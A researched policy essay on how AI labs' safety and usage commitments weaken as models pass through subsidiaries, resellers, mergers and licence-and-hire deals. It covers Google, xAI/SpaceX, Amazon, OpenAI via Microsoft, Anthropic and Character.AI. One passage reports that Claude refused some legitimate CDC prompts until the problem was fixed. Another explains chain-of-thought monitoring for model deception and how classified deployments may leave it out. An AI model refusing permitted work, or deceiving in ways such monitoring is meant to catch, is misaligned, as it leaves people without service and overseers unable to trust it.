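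However, Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, officially citing a lack of resources. The withdrawal suggests that Google still turns down some weapons work when the purpose is obvious. A general-purpose contract is harder to review this way because Google does not know in advance what the customer will do with the model.

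The evidence supports different grades for different claims:

- **Documented:** models developed at Google DeepMind reach military customers through other parts of Google. The award record and Google's own announcements establish this.
- **Alleged:** these sales broke the 2014 condition. TIME and Turner describe a condition broad enough to forbid them, but the text is not public.
- **Possible:** the sales violate DeepMind's 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. Turner argues that supplying an army that wants such weapons amounts to supporting them. Nobody has shown that Gemini is part of one.

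Turner raises another possible gap, which relates more directly to frontier safety. An AI model's "chain of thought" is the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and developers read it for signs that the model is deceiving them. Google DeepMind's safety framework discusses this kind of monitoring. Turner infers that a classified military network has no connection that would let Google do it, and he doubts that the armed forces have staff trained to do it. If he is right, a safeguard in the lab's framework may be missing from a deployment that a sister company arranged. The gap would also affect Google's promise at the White House in September 2026 to monitor its models during deployment.

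### The staff protest and the union vote

Turner spent two months trying to stop the deal. About 250 staff signed a petition he organised asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose any agreement without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for a review body of seven senior staff, including two from Google Cloud, that would advise on military contracts. A yearly report to AI staff would disclose any cases where management overrode the body. Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, but Turner had received no assessment from them when Google signed the deal. By then, more than 600 employees had written to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to oppose classified work.

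In May, workers at DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, explains that the reported 98% vote in favour was held only among CWU members at DeepMind, not among staff in general. Google DeepMind made the same point, and added that it valued constructive dialogue with employees. The workers wanted Google to restore the 2018 ban on AI for weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

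After talks failed, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot, according to *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED. A CWU official said management had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise. The company said it had acted in good faith throughout. The staff ballot had not yet taken place by 1 December, when *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the number of employees the union would represent at 1,200.

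Steinhorn reports management's legal argument that a union could negotiate over pay and conditions, such as hours and holidays, but not over which contracts the company takes. British law gives this some support. When the committee imposes recognition on an employer, the union gains the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but it can bargain over anything else only if the employer agrees.

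The corporate structure weakens the union's position too. Its members would be in London, and the company that holds the Pentagon contract is in Virginia. The union might win its members the right to refuse military projects, but someone who improves Gemini for the general public also improves the model the Pentagon uses. A researcher would have to stop working on Gemini altogether to avoid contributing.

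Some staff have concluded that their only option is to leave. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli armed forces. She then published her employment contract, which barred her for life from disparaging DeepMind. Steinhorn writes that the company is now looking to amend such clauses retroactively. These clauses may have helped keep the details of internal promises, including the 2014 condition, secret.

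### xAI, X and SpaceX

xAI, which developed the Grok models and signed the safety pledges, was later absorbed in a reorganisation of Elon Musk's companies. Much of Grok's audience came through X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Musk controlled both, but they were separate companies when xAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and X did not sign.

The table shows the company that acted at each step, or the one named in the reports. Several of the 2026 dates come from DoNews' *xAI*, a list of dated headlines on a Chinese technology site.

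| Date | Event | Company named |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Signing of the Seoul commitments | xAI |
| March 2025 | Purchase of X, which puts both under one holding company | xAI |
| January 2026 | New limits on Grok's image editing | X |
| February 2026 | Merger with xAI | SpaceX |
| May 2026 | Musk announces the end of xAI as a separate company | xAI, SpaceX |
| July 2026 | Official change of name | SpaceXAI |
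| September 2026 | Release of Grok 4.7 | SpaceX |
| September 2026 | Signing of the White House accord | xAI, SpaceX AI or SpaceX, depending on the account |

#### The image scandal of January 2026

In early January 2026, people on X were using Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised pictures, which Grok posted in public replies. xAI had developed the model and also offered it in its own app, but X ran the service where most of this happened. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI.

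Musk put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X announced restrictions in mid-January. According to DoNews, it stopped Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes, tightened the rules on images of minors and limited image generation to paying users.

The split between xAI and X is a possible gap in the safety pledges, but there is no evidence that either company used it. The sexualised images would probably have fallen outside xAI's safety commitments even if X had signed them too. The Seoul commitments were about severe risks, and the thresholds in xAI's safety framework concern such things as weapons and cyberattacks. xAI's usage policy was more relevant, since it prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. But that policy was a rule for users,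 and both companies, which by then had the same owner, can be blamed for the failure to enforce it.

#### After the merger with SpaceX

SpaceX announced its merger with xAI in early February. Musk said the purpose was to build data centres in space, where solar power is plentiful. In May, he said that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) dates the official name change to July, and *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Grok would operate under the new name. But *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) names SpaceX as the company behind the September release. Sources also differ on which of these companies supplies the Pentagon. Nolan lists xAI among the companies that accepted the "any lawful purpose" terms, whereas the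 official whom Turner quotes named SpaceX.

When one company merges into another, the surviving company normally takes on the other's debts and contracts, but a voluntary pledge is usually neither. Unless SpaceX adopts xAI's promises, it can argue that they ended with xAI, and critics can reply that the same people are building the same models. SpaceX does not appear to have publicly restated the Seoul commitments. The White House accord only partly replaces them, because its published duties include no promise like the one made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep within limits.

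Records show that the reorganisation ended the signatory's existence as an independent company, but its promises may or may not have lapsed as a result. The merger could also improve accountability. If SpaceX is the signatory of the White House accord, as the government's list suggests, one company is now responsible for Grok whether people use it on X, in its own app or at the Pentagon, whereas the earlier promises did not cover X in 2024.

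### Rekognition and Ring

On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, the face-matching software its cloud business sells. It said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass rules on facial recognition. In May 2021, it extended the pause until further notice.

Amazon also owns Ring, a doorbell camera maker it bought in 2018. At the time of the announcement, Ring had partnerships with more than a thousand American police departments, whose officers could ask residents for video through Ring's app. Civil liberties groups objected that Amazon was stepping back from police surveillance in one business while expanding it in another.

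The partnerships continued without breaking the pause or getting around it. Amazon had promised to withhold facial recognition, not video, and Ring had told a US senator in 2019 that its cameras did not offer the technology. An officer could still run a Ring video through another company's face-matching software. A pause on Amazon's software could not prevent that, whichever Amazon subsidiary had supplied the video.

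In late 2025, Amazon's subsidiary Ring introduced Familiar Faces, a feature that lets owners label people who regularly appear on their cameras. If police obtained those labels, Amazon's 2020 pause on police use of facial recognition might not apply, because Amazon has described the pause's scope inconsistently. The headline of the 2020 announcement referred to Rekognition, but the text referred to "Amazon's facial recognition technology", which could include Ring's. The later terms of Amazon's cloud business limit the pause to police use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, which excludes Ring. Familiar Faces is a product for homeowners, and there is no public evidence that Amazon has used Ring to give police the face matching it withheld from them in 2020.

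## Selling models through another company's cloud

A lab that sells through an independent cloud company should be in a stronger position than one that sells through a sister company, because it can negotiate the licence or refuse the deal. With a sister company, the lab depends on their common parent to uphold its rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sold models to the American armed forces through other companies. OpenAI banned military use, but its reseller, Microsoft, applied its own terms. Anthropic got its partners to accept two limits on military use, which led to a public dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

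### How a usage policy gets lost in a resale

A typical resale has three steps:

1. The developer licenses a model to a cloud company, which may then run it on its own computers and sell access.
2. The customer signs the cloud company's terms, including the cloud company's usage policy.
3. The customer sends its prompts to the cloud company. The developer may never learn who the customer is.

A contract normally binds only its parties. The customer has no agreement with the developer, so the usage policy on the developer's website does not bind the customer. The developer can solve this with a flow-down clause in the licence, which requires the cloud company to impose the same restrictions on its customers. Alternatively, each customer can accept the developer's terms alongside the cloud company's. Amazon has used the second method for other developers' models on Bedrock, its catalogue of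 AI models.

Enforcement is still awkward. If a customer breaks a restriction that the cloud company passed on, the developer usually has to complain to the cloud company, which would lose revenue by cutting the customer off. The developer can threaten to end the cloud company's licence, but ending it would also cut off every customer who obeyed the rules.

Sometimes more than one company stands between the developer and the user. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) names Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies, as an early adopter of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's secret and top-secret clouds. If Palantir builds such a model into software for an agency, three contracts separate OpenAI from the analyst who uses it. A restriction left out of any one of them may never reach the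 analyst.

### OpenAI's ban and Microsoft's terms

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* observed that the policy would seemingly rule out any official use by the Pentagon, however harmless.

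Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a licence to sell the same models through its Azure OpenAI service. In June 2023, it opened the service to customers of Azure Government, its cloud for American public bodies. Data Center Knowledge listed the Defense Department among those customers and reported that the department's Defense Technical Information Center, which collects and shares military research, would experiment with the models. A Pentagon spokesperson confirmed in DefenseScoop's *AI models will soon be trained with data* that the centre was working with Microsoft on AI tools for studying that research. The spokesperson described plans, so this does not prove that the centre went on to use the models.

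WIRED reported in March 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon experimented with Azure OpenAI in 2023. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarises the report. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed on the record that the service became available to the American government that year, under Microsoft's terms of service, but did not say when the Pentagon got access.

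Microsoft was also looking for military customers while the ban was in force. In October 2023, a Microsoft employee gave a presentation on uses of OpenAI's tools at a Pentagon training seminar. Among other uses, the employee suggested that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could make pictures for training battle management systems, the software commanders use to follow a battle and direct fire. When The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) revealed the presentation, Microsoft said this was only a potential use and had not begun.

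Microsoft told The Intercept that if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a contract with Microsoft, Microsoft's usage policies would apply. OpenAI told The Intercept that it had taken no part in the presentation, had sold the Defense Department nothing, and had no partnerships with defence agencies for such purposes. It added that its policies prohibited using its tools to develop weapons or injure people. All of this could be true while the Pentagon used OpenAI's models, because the Pentagon could get them through Microsoft, under Microsoft's policies, without OpenAI making a sale.

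OpenAI would also have struggled to notice a breach. In *Azure OpenAI service is now available in Azure Government*, Microsoft promised government customers that their data would not be available to OpenAI, and that their prompts and the models' answers would not be available to Microsoft. This is a sensible protection for a public body's data, but it meant that neither company could routinely check what the customer was doing.

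Documents show that Microsoft offered OpenAI's models to the American government under its own terms while OpenAI's ban stood, and that a Pentagon unit planned to try them. The Pentagon allegedly ran trials in 2023, which the earlier announcement makes quite plausible. It is unknown whether any such trials broke an agreement, because the licence is not public. The licence may have let Microsoft set its own terms from the start, in which case OpenAI's public ban only ever covered OpenAI's own customers, though nothing in the policy's wording indicated this. The two companies had a joint safety board, but its job was to review new models, not to vet individual customers.

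#### After the ban

OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" when it rewrote its usage policy in January 2024. The new text still prohibited using the service to harm people or to develop or use weapons. A spokesperson said the change was meant to "provide clarity" and that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The change also brought OpenAI's public policy closer to what Microsoft was already selling.

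The companies kept referring questions to each other's contracts even when there was no ban to get around. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) describes a September 2024 document showing that US Africa Command got approval to buy less than $15 million of Azure services without considering other sellers. The document listed "OpenAI tools" among the features the command needed. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Africa Command and referred the reporters to Microsoft, which did not immediately respond.

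Outsiders can easily miss sales of this kind. In early 2026, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as the only large commercial AI maker whose models the Pentagon had approved for use, and Gizmodo called it the only AI company cleared for the military's classified systems. But ten months earlier, Microsoft had announced that it could sell OpenAI's models to the government at every classification level. These accounts are much harder to reconcile if one counts models than if one counts the companies holding the clearance, because Microsoft held the clearance to sell OpenAI's models.

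### Anthropic's limits and its partners

Anthropic also reached the armed forces through an intermediary. According to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through several partners' platforms.

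Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not try to ban military use outright. The usage policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted by January 2026 was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded in its August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

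So the two limits did bind the partners, but it is less clear how far they bound the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, complained in a memo that the company had questioned a use of Claude that was "clearly permitted" by its contract with the Pentagon's prime contractor. He did not name the contractor, though Palantir is the obvious candidate. His complaint suggests that officials thought the terms between Anthropic and the contractor set what the Pentagon could do, but it does not establish that the Pentagon had promised anyone to respect those terms.

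Nor could Anthropic have enforced the limits itself. The court found that they were purely contractual:

- Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts.
- It could not alter Claude or shut it down once a partner had installed it.
- Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring system could not block anything.

Anthropic would have learned that somebody had used Claude for a forbidden purpose only if a partner, an official or a journalist had revealed it. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed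 Iranian schoolchildren. Identifying targets does not necessarily breach a ban on autonomous weapons, since a person may still decide whether to fire, but a developer that does not know whether its model was used in a strike cannot know whether a person made that decision.

#### The dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted Claude for GenAI.mil, its platform for giving staff access to AI models. It asked Anthropic to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to include "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services.

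Under that order, the customer at the end of the chain sets terms for everyone above it, like a flow-down clause in reverse. A reseller that accepts the wording needs an equally broad licence from the developer, or it has promised the Pentagon something it has no right to sell. The developer can therefore keep its limits only if it is willing to lose the customer.

Anthropic said it was willing to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the court recorded that Amodei repeatedly offered to do so. The government went much further than changing suppliers. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label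 meant for suppliers that might sabotage its systems.

Hegseth's announcement threatened Anthropic's sales far beyond the Pentagon, because the large cloud companies that resell Claude are also military contractors. According to Gizmodo, Microsoft was the first major company to say it would keep offering Anthropic's products to its clients.

In August, the California court ruled that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, though it accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation that the Pentagon had made under another law. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in October Anthropic asked the full appeals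 court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

Other developers can also pass restrictions down through partners, which is legally straightforward and at first worked here without any recorded objection from the Pentagon. But the arrangement lasted only until a customer with enough power objected, and insisting on the restrictions then had far worse consequences than one lost contract.

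### One restriction in five sales

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on the day the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI told The Intercept that the signed agreement forbids the Pentagon to use its models for domestic mass surveillance, controlling autonomous weapons or automating high-stakes decisions. However, a source told Axios (*OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*) that the restrictions reflect existing American law and Pentagon policy and were not meant to create new standards. The Intercept likewise concluded that the deal allows whatever the government considers legal. If so, the restrictions add little unless the law or policy changes, in which case they might still bind the Pentagon.

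The table compares the terms on autonomous weapons in five sales of AI models to the Pentagon.

| Sale | Whose terms | Autonomous weapons | Developer's means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models through Microsoft, 2023 | Microsoft's | OpenAI banned all military use, but Microsoft said its own policies applied | None known; OpenAI had no access to customers' data |
| Claude through Palantir and other partners, to early 2026 | Anthropic's government policy, accepted by the partners | Prohibited | None; Anthropic could not see prompts |
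| OpenAI directly, from February 2026 | OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon | OpenAI's models may not direct them | Unclear; the government blacked out the section on oversight |
| Google directly, from April 2026 | Google's amended contract | AI "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | Unclear; Google has no veto over lawful decisions |
| OpenAI's models through Microsoft, from May 2026 | Microsoft's agreement with the Pentagon | Unclear | Unclear |

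The last row is a possible gap in OpenAI's restrictions. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that seven companies signed agreements for classified networks in May, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. A military unit might therefore be able to get the same OpenAI model from either OpenAI or Microsoft. OpenAI's restrictions are in its own agreement, so they would cover a purchase from Microsoft only if Microsoft's licence or Microsoft's own agreement with the Pentagon repeats them. It is not publicly known whether either does.

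#### Limits built into the model

A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests. These refusals need no flow-down clause, because they are part of the model. In 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Nobody wanted these refusals, but they still applied after the model had passed through the whole chain of contracts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

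Customers therefore bargain over refusals too. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing people briefed on the matter, that Google and xAI removed some restrictions from their models for GenAI.mil, while OpenAI supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its usual safeguards. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) cites a contract document, released to the publication, that described special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both say this was a draft and that the final contract has no such wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation, so its status is not entirely settled. It at least suggests that the Pentagon saw refusals as a real constraint.

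### Other developers' models in the cloud catalogues

Microsoft and Amazon have signed pledges about testing their own frontier models, but they also sell other developers' models through their clouds, and those developers may have made weaker pledges or none.

In January 2025, Microsoft added R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, to its catalogue within ten days of its release. Microsoft said R1 had gone through red-teaming, automated behaviour checks and security reviews, and it switched on a content filter that customers could opt out of. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing in May that the company had also changed the model to remove harmful side effects, but he didn't explain what those were. Also in May, Microsoft added xAI's Grok 3, which it hosted and billed for itself.

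Microsoft's framework for frontier models probably required none of this. The company published the framework in February 2025, after R1 had gone on sale. A company's framework most naturally concerns the models it develops, though one could read the phrase "a model" in Microsoft's to include models it hosts. If the framework covers only models Microsoft develops, the company tested R1 by choice and could skip the tests for the next model it hosts without breaking a promise.

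Grok was different because its developer, xAI, had signed the Seoul commitments. A customer buying Grok 3 from Microsoft could at least look to xAI's framework. But that framework was loosely worded and Microsoft's own promise was unclear, so the customer still had no firm commitment from either company.

Amazon's framework is clearer, since it almost certainly doesn't cover the models from Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and others in the Bedrock catalogue. When Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1, it recommended that customers add Amazon's filtering tools, which left much of the decision about filtering to them.

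A cloud company's own rules matter more than usual when it hosts R1. DeepSeek published the model's weights under a licence that sets no limits on use, so the cloud company has no developer's policy to pass on to customers. Any restriction on them has to come from the law or from the cloud company itself.

Cloud companies can test other developers' models thoroughly when a customer insists. Before the Pentagon began using a new Claude model, outside cloud providers and the Pentagon ran security tests and evaluations without Anthropic's supervision. They gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with human answers and expected results. But the tests were meant to establish whether the model was secure and fit for the Pentagon's work, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon could still pass them.

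### Is a cloud seller a neutral carrier?

A cloud company could object that it is no more responsible for its customers' prompts than a telephone company is for what its callers say. Customers pay partly for confidentiality, which they would lose if the company read their prompts to enforce a usage policy. On a classified network, the company would usually have no right to read them.

The objection also has a democratic version, which applies to developers as well as cloud providers. Albergotti argues that people in the armed forces will probably make the decisions because they will be held accountable for what happens, and that no contract could ensure that such general software was never misused. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a critic of military AI, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private companies to make decisions in warfare that are ultimately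 a state's responsibility, including what guardrails its forces work under.

The comparison with a telephone company fits Microsoft's conduct badly, because telephone companies do not suggest what their customers should talk about. Microsoft proposed particular military uses of OpenAI's models and advertised the models to defence customers for sorting and cross-referencing intelligence. Africa Command wanted Azure partly because it came with OpenAI's tools, so the models were part of what Microsoft was selling. A cloud company also chooses which models to list and already has its own usage policy, whereas telephone companies must generally accept all customers on equal terms.

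The objection is still a good one against a duty to monitor every prompt. It is much weaker against a duty to include the developer's restrictions in the customer's contract, or to test a model before listing it, because the seller can do both without reading anything a customer writes. Competition is the practical difficulty, because if Microsoft put strict terms on R1, customers who disliked them could download the model and run it themselves. A developer that keeps its weights private has more power, since it can demand the same clause from every cloud company that wants to sell its model.

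## Partnerships, licences and hiring deals

Some partners get only a finished product, as a cloud company does when it resells a model, but others get resources such as a lab's unreleased models, training methods or engineers. They can use these to develop and release AI under their own safety rules. If the lab refuses to release something, a partner or a group of former employees may release it instead.

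### How work leaves a company and comes back

Suppose that a lab's safety reviewers block the release of a chatbot. The work can continue elsewhere and later return:

1. The engineers who built the chatbot resign and found a start-up. They take their know-how with them, but the lab's release rules no longer apply to them.
2. The lab sells the start-up computing power and accepts a convertible note, a debt that it can later exchange for shares. This gives it a financial interest in the start-up but no control.
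3. The start-up builds a similar chatbot and releases it. If the chatbot harms someone, the victim's obvious target is the start-up.
4. If the chatbot succeeds, the lab pays for a licence to the start-up's technology and hires the leading engineers back.

The last step is a licence-and-hire deal, sometimes called an "acquihire". The start-up survives as a separate company and keeps its debts, lawsuits and promises. The table compares this with the two usual ways of taking over a company.

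| | Buying its shares | Merging with it | Licence and hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading staff** | Stay at the start-up, now a subsidiary | Move to the buyer | Move to the buyer |
| **Technology** | Stays with the subsidiary | Moves to the buyer | The start-up keeps it, and the buyer may use it |
| **Debts and lawsuits** | Stay with the subsidiary, which the buyer now owns | Pass to the buyer | Stay with the start-up |
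| **Safety promises** | Stay with the subsidiary | Unclear | Stay with the start-up, which may no longer do the work |

This protection is incomplete, because an American court can hold the buyer liable for the start-up's debts if the deal was a fraud on creditors or was in effect a merger. The buyer also remains liable for its own actions. Licence-and-hire deals are quick, and a buyer may hope that competition authorities won't treat them as mergers, so choosing one doesn't prove that a company wanted to escape liability.

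### Google and Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were Google engineers who worked on LaMDA, a language model trained on dialogue. In 2021, they asked Google to release it to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some of its employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words because they expect someone to be behind what they read. This account comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida that takes one plaintiff's allegations as true, as the law requires early in a case. In *A.F. v. Character Technologies* (2024), two Texas families alleged that Google had also held back Meena, another chatbot De Freitas had helped invent at the company, because it was too dangerous.

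Google encouraged the two engineers to stay and keep developing the technology. They allegedly began work on their start-up while Google still employed them, and in November 2021 they left to found Character Technologies. About a year later, the company launched Character.AI, which lets people chat with simulated celebrities, fictional characters and supposed therapists. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages twelve and up.

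In May 2023, Google Cloud agreed to supply the specialised chips that ran Character.AI's model, and Google received a convertible note. Character.AI also raised $193 million from investors around that time. On 2 August 2024, it announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its model. Google rehired both founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, hired several other key employees and gave up the note. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Shazeer now co-leads Gemini and that De Freitas is a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

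In February 2024, before the deal, a 14-year-old user, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months in intense conversations with Character.AI's characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the start-up, its founders, Google and Alphabet that October. She alleged that the founders had formed the company to bypass Google's safety protocols and protect Google's brand, and had then returned to Google, leaving behind "a shell of a company". Two months later, the Texas families made a similar case, alleging that Google had known about the founders' plans and helped them, and that the start-up's product was never meant to pay for itself.

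Google rejected this. Its spokesperson said that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it" (Brittain, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*).

The order of events fits a simpler explanation at least as well as it fits the plaintiffs' theory, namely that two engineers left because Google would not release their work, and Google later paid to get them back. Google asked the founders to stay, which it would have had no reason to do if it had wanted a start-up to take the risk for it. The cloud deal came eighteen months after they left. By then, Google had released its own chatbot, Bard, which at first ran on a version of LaMDA, so it no longer needed anyone else to test the technology on the public.

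Google's answer is also narrower than it sounds. The companies did have separate owners, but Google supplied the chips, held a note that could have made it a shareholder, and eventually obtained the model and the people who had built it. Work that Google had declined to release continued outside the company, and the people behind it came back. Those facts are documented, but it is only alleged that anyone planned this from the start.

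### What the Garcia ruling decided

Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in May 2025. She had to assume Garcia's allegations were true and decide whether Google could be liable. She let every claim proceed except one for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

#### Google as a supplier

Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the final product, and this made the product defective and caused the harm. Google argued that Garcia had not identified any Google component in the app.

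Conway partly agreed. Google would not have supplied a component if the start-up had only used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the founders first built the underlying model at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. Conway held that these allegations were enough for the claim to continue. By her reasoning, a lab might count as a supplier to a start-up founded by its former employees if they built the model at the lab, but not if the start-up only used the lab's published research.

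Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the start-up. That claim requires Google to have actually known about the wrongdoing and given substantial help. Routine business services do not count as substantial help, but Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its cloud services to the start-up's needs. She cited Google's internal research into the dangers of LaMDA as evidence that Google knew. The research that led Google to hold the chatbot back could also help show that Google knew what the start-up was releasing, so a company worried about lawsuits might prefer to do less of it.

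A smaller part of the ruling concerns what a buyer gains from a licence. Garcia claimed that Google had unjustly enriched itself at her son's expense. Conway held that access to models trained on users' data was too indirect a benefit to support the claim, but that direct access to the son's data might be enough. Garcia could try to prove that Google had such access.

#### Alphabet and the "shell"

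The ruling does not establish whether a parent company is responsible for its subsidiary's dealings with a start-up. At a hearing in April 2025, Garcia's side told the court that she wished to drop Alphabet from the case. Conway dismissed the claims against Alphabet without prejudice, so Garcia could bring them again, and did not consider whether Alphabet was responsible as Google's parent. The defendants had also said that only Google held the licence.

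The allegation that the start-up was a way round Google's safety rules came up on the separate question of whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders personally. Neither founder was based in Florida, so Garcia had to argue that the company was their "alter ego". That requires proof that they dominated the company, used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and caused harm by doing so. Conway wrote that the allegations "conceivably could support" the theory and allowed time to gather evidence. She did not find that Character.AI was a front for anyone, and the theory would have made the founders, not Google, answerable for the company.

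In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and families from several other states. According to Nolan, they did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. If the settlement holds, no court will decide in these cases whether the allegation is true, and internal documents that might have shown what Google expected when the founders left may never become public.

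### Inflection's promises after the Microsoft deal

Inflection, unlike Character.AI, had signed the White House commitments. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and took a non-exclusive licence to its models. Microsoft paid about $650 million, according to press reports. The CMA cleared the deal that September.

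Inflection's promises legally stayed with the company, and it made more by signing the Seoul commitments in May 2024, two months after most of its team had left. But under new management it turned to selling AI tools to businesses, and a company that has stopped making frontier models can keep a promise to test new ones without doing anything. Inflection is not among the twelve companies whose safety frameworks METR compared in December 2025.

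The public probably lost little, because Microsoft also signed both pledges, which therefore covered frontier models the engineers built at either company. Inflection's own 2023 safety policy did not carry over to Microsoft, which had no duty to adopt it and did not publish its own framework until eleven months after the deal. Until then, the public could judge the team's work only against the general wording of the joint pledges and Microsoft's existing internal standards.

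If the buyer had signed nothing, none of the promises would have applied to the engineers' new work. Inflection would still have appeared on both lists of signatories, and nothing on them would have shown that its frontier work had moved to a company without commitments.

### GPT-4 in India

A partner may also promise to follow a joint safety procedure and then skip it. Microsoft and OpenAI established the processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft described the board's job as reviewing models above certain levels of ability before their first release or "downstream deployment", which would include use in a partner's product. On paper, this was a sensible way to handle a partner with its own rules, because the same review applied to both companies.

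In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, on users in India. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the New York Times (Roose, 2024), some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. Fortune (2023) brought wider attention to one such complaint, made by a user in November 2022, when it covered the chatbot's early problems.

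Microsoft's account changed over time:

- **February 2023:** A spokesperson told Semafor that Microsoft had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models".
- **June 2024, before publication:** Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told Roose that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.
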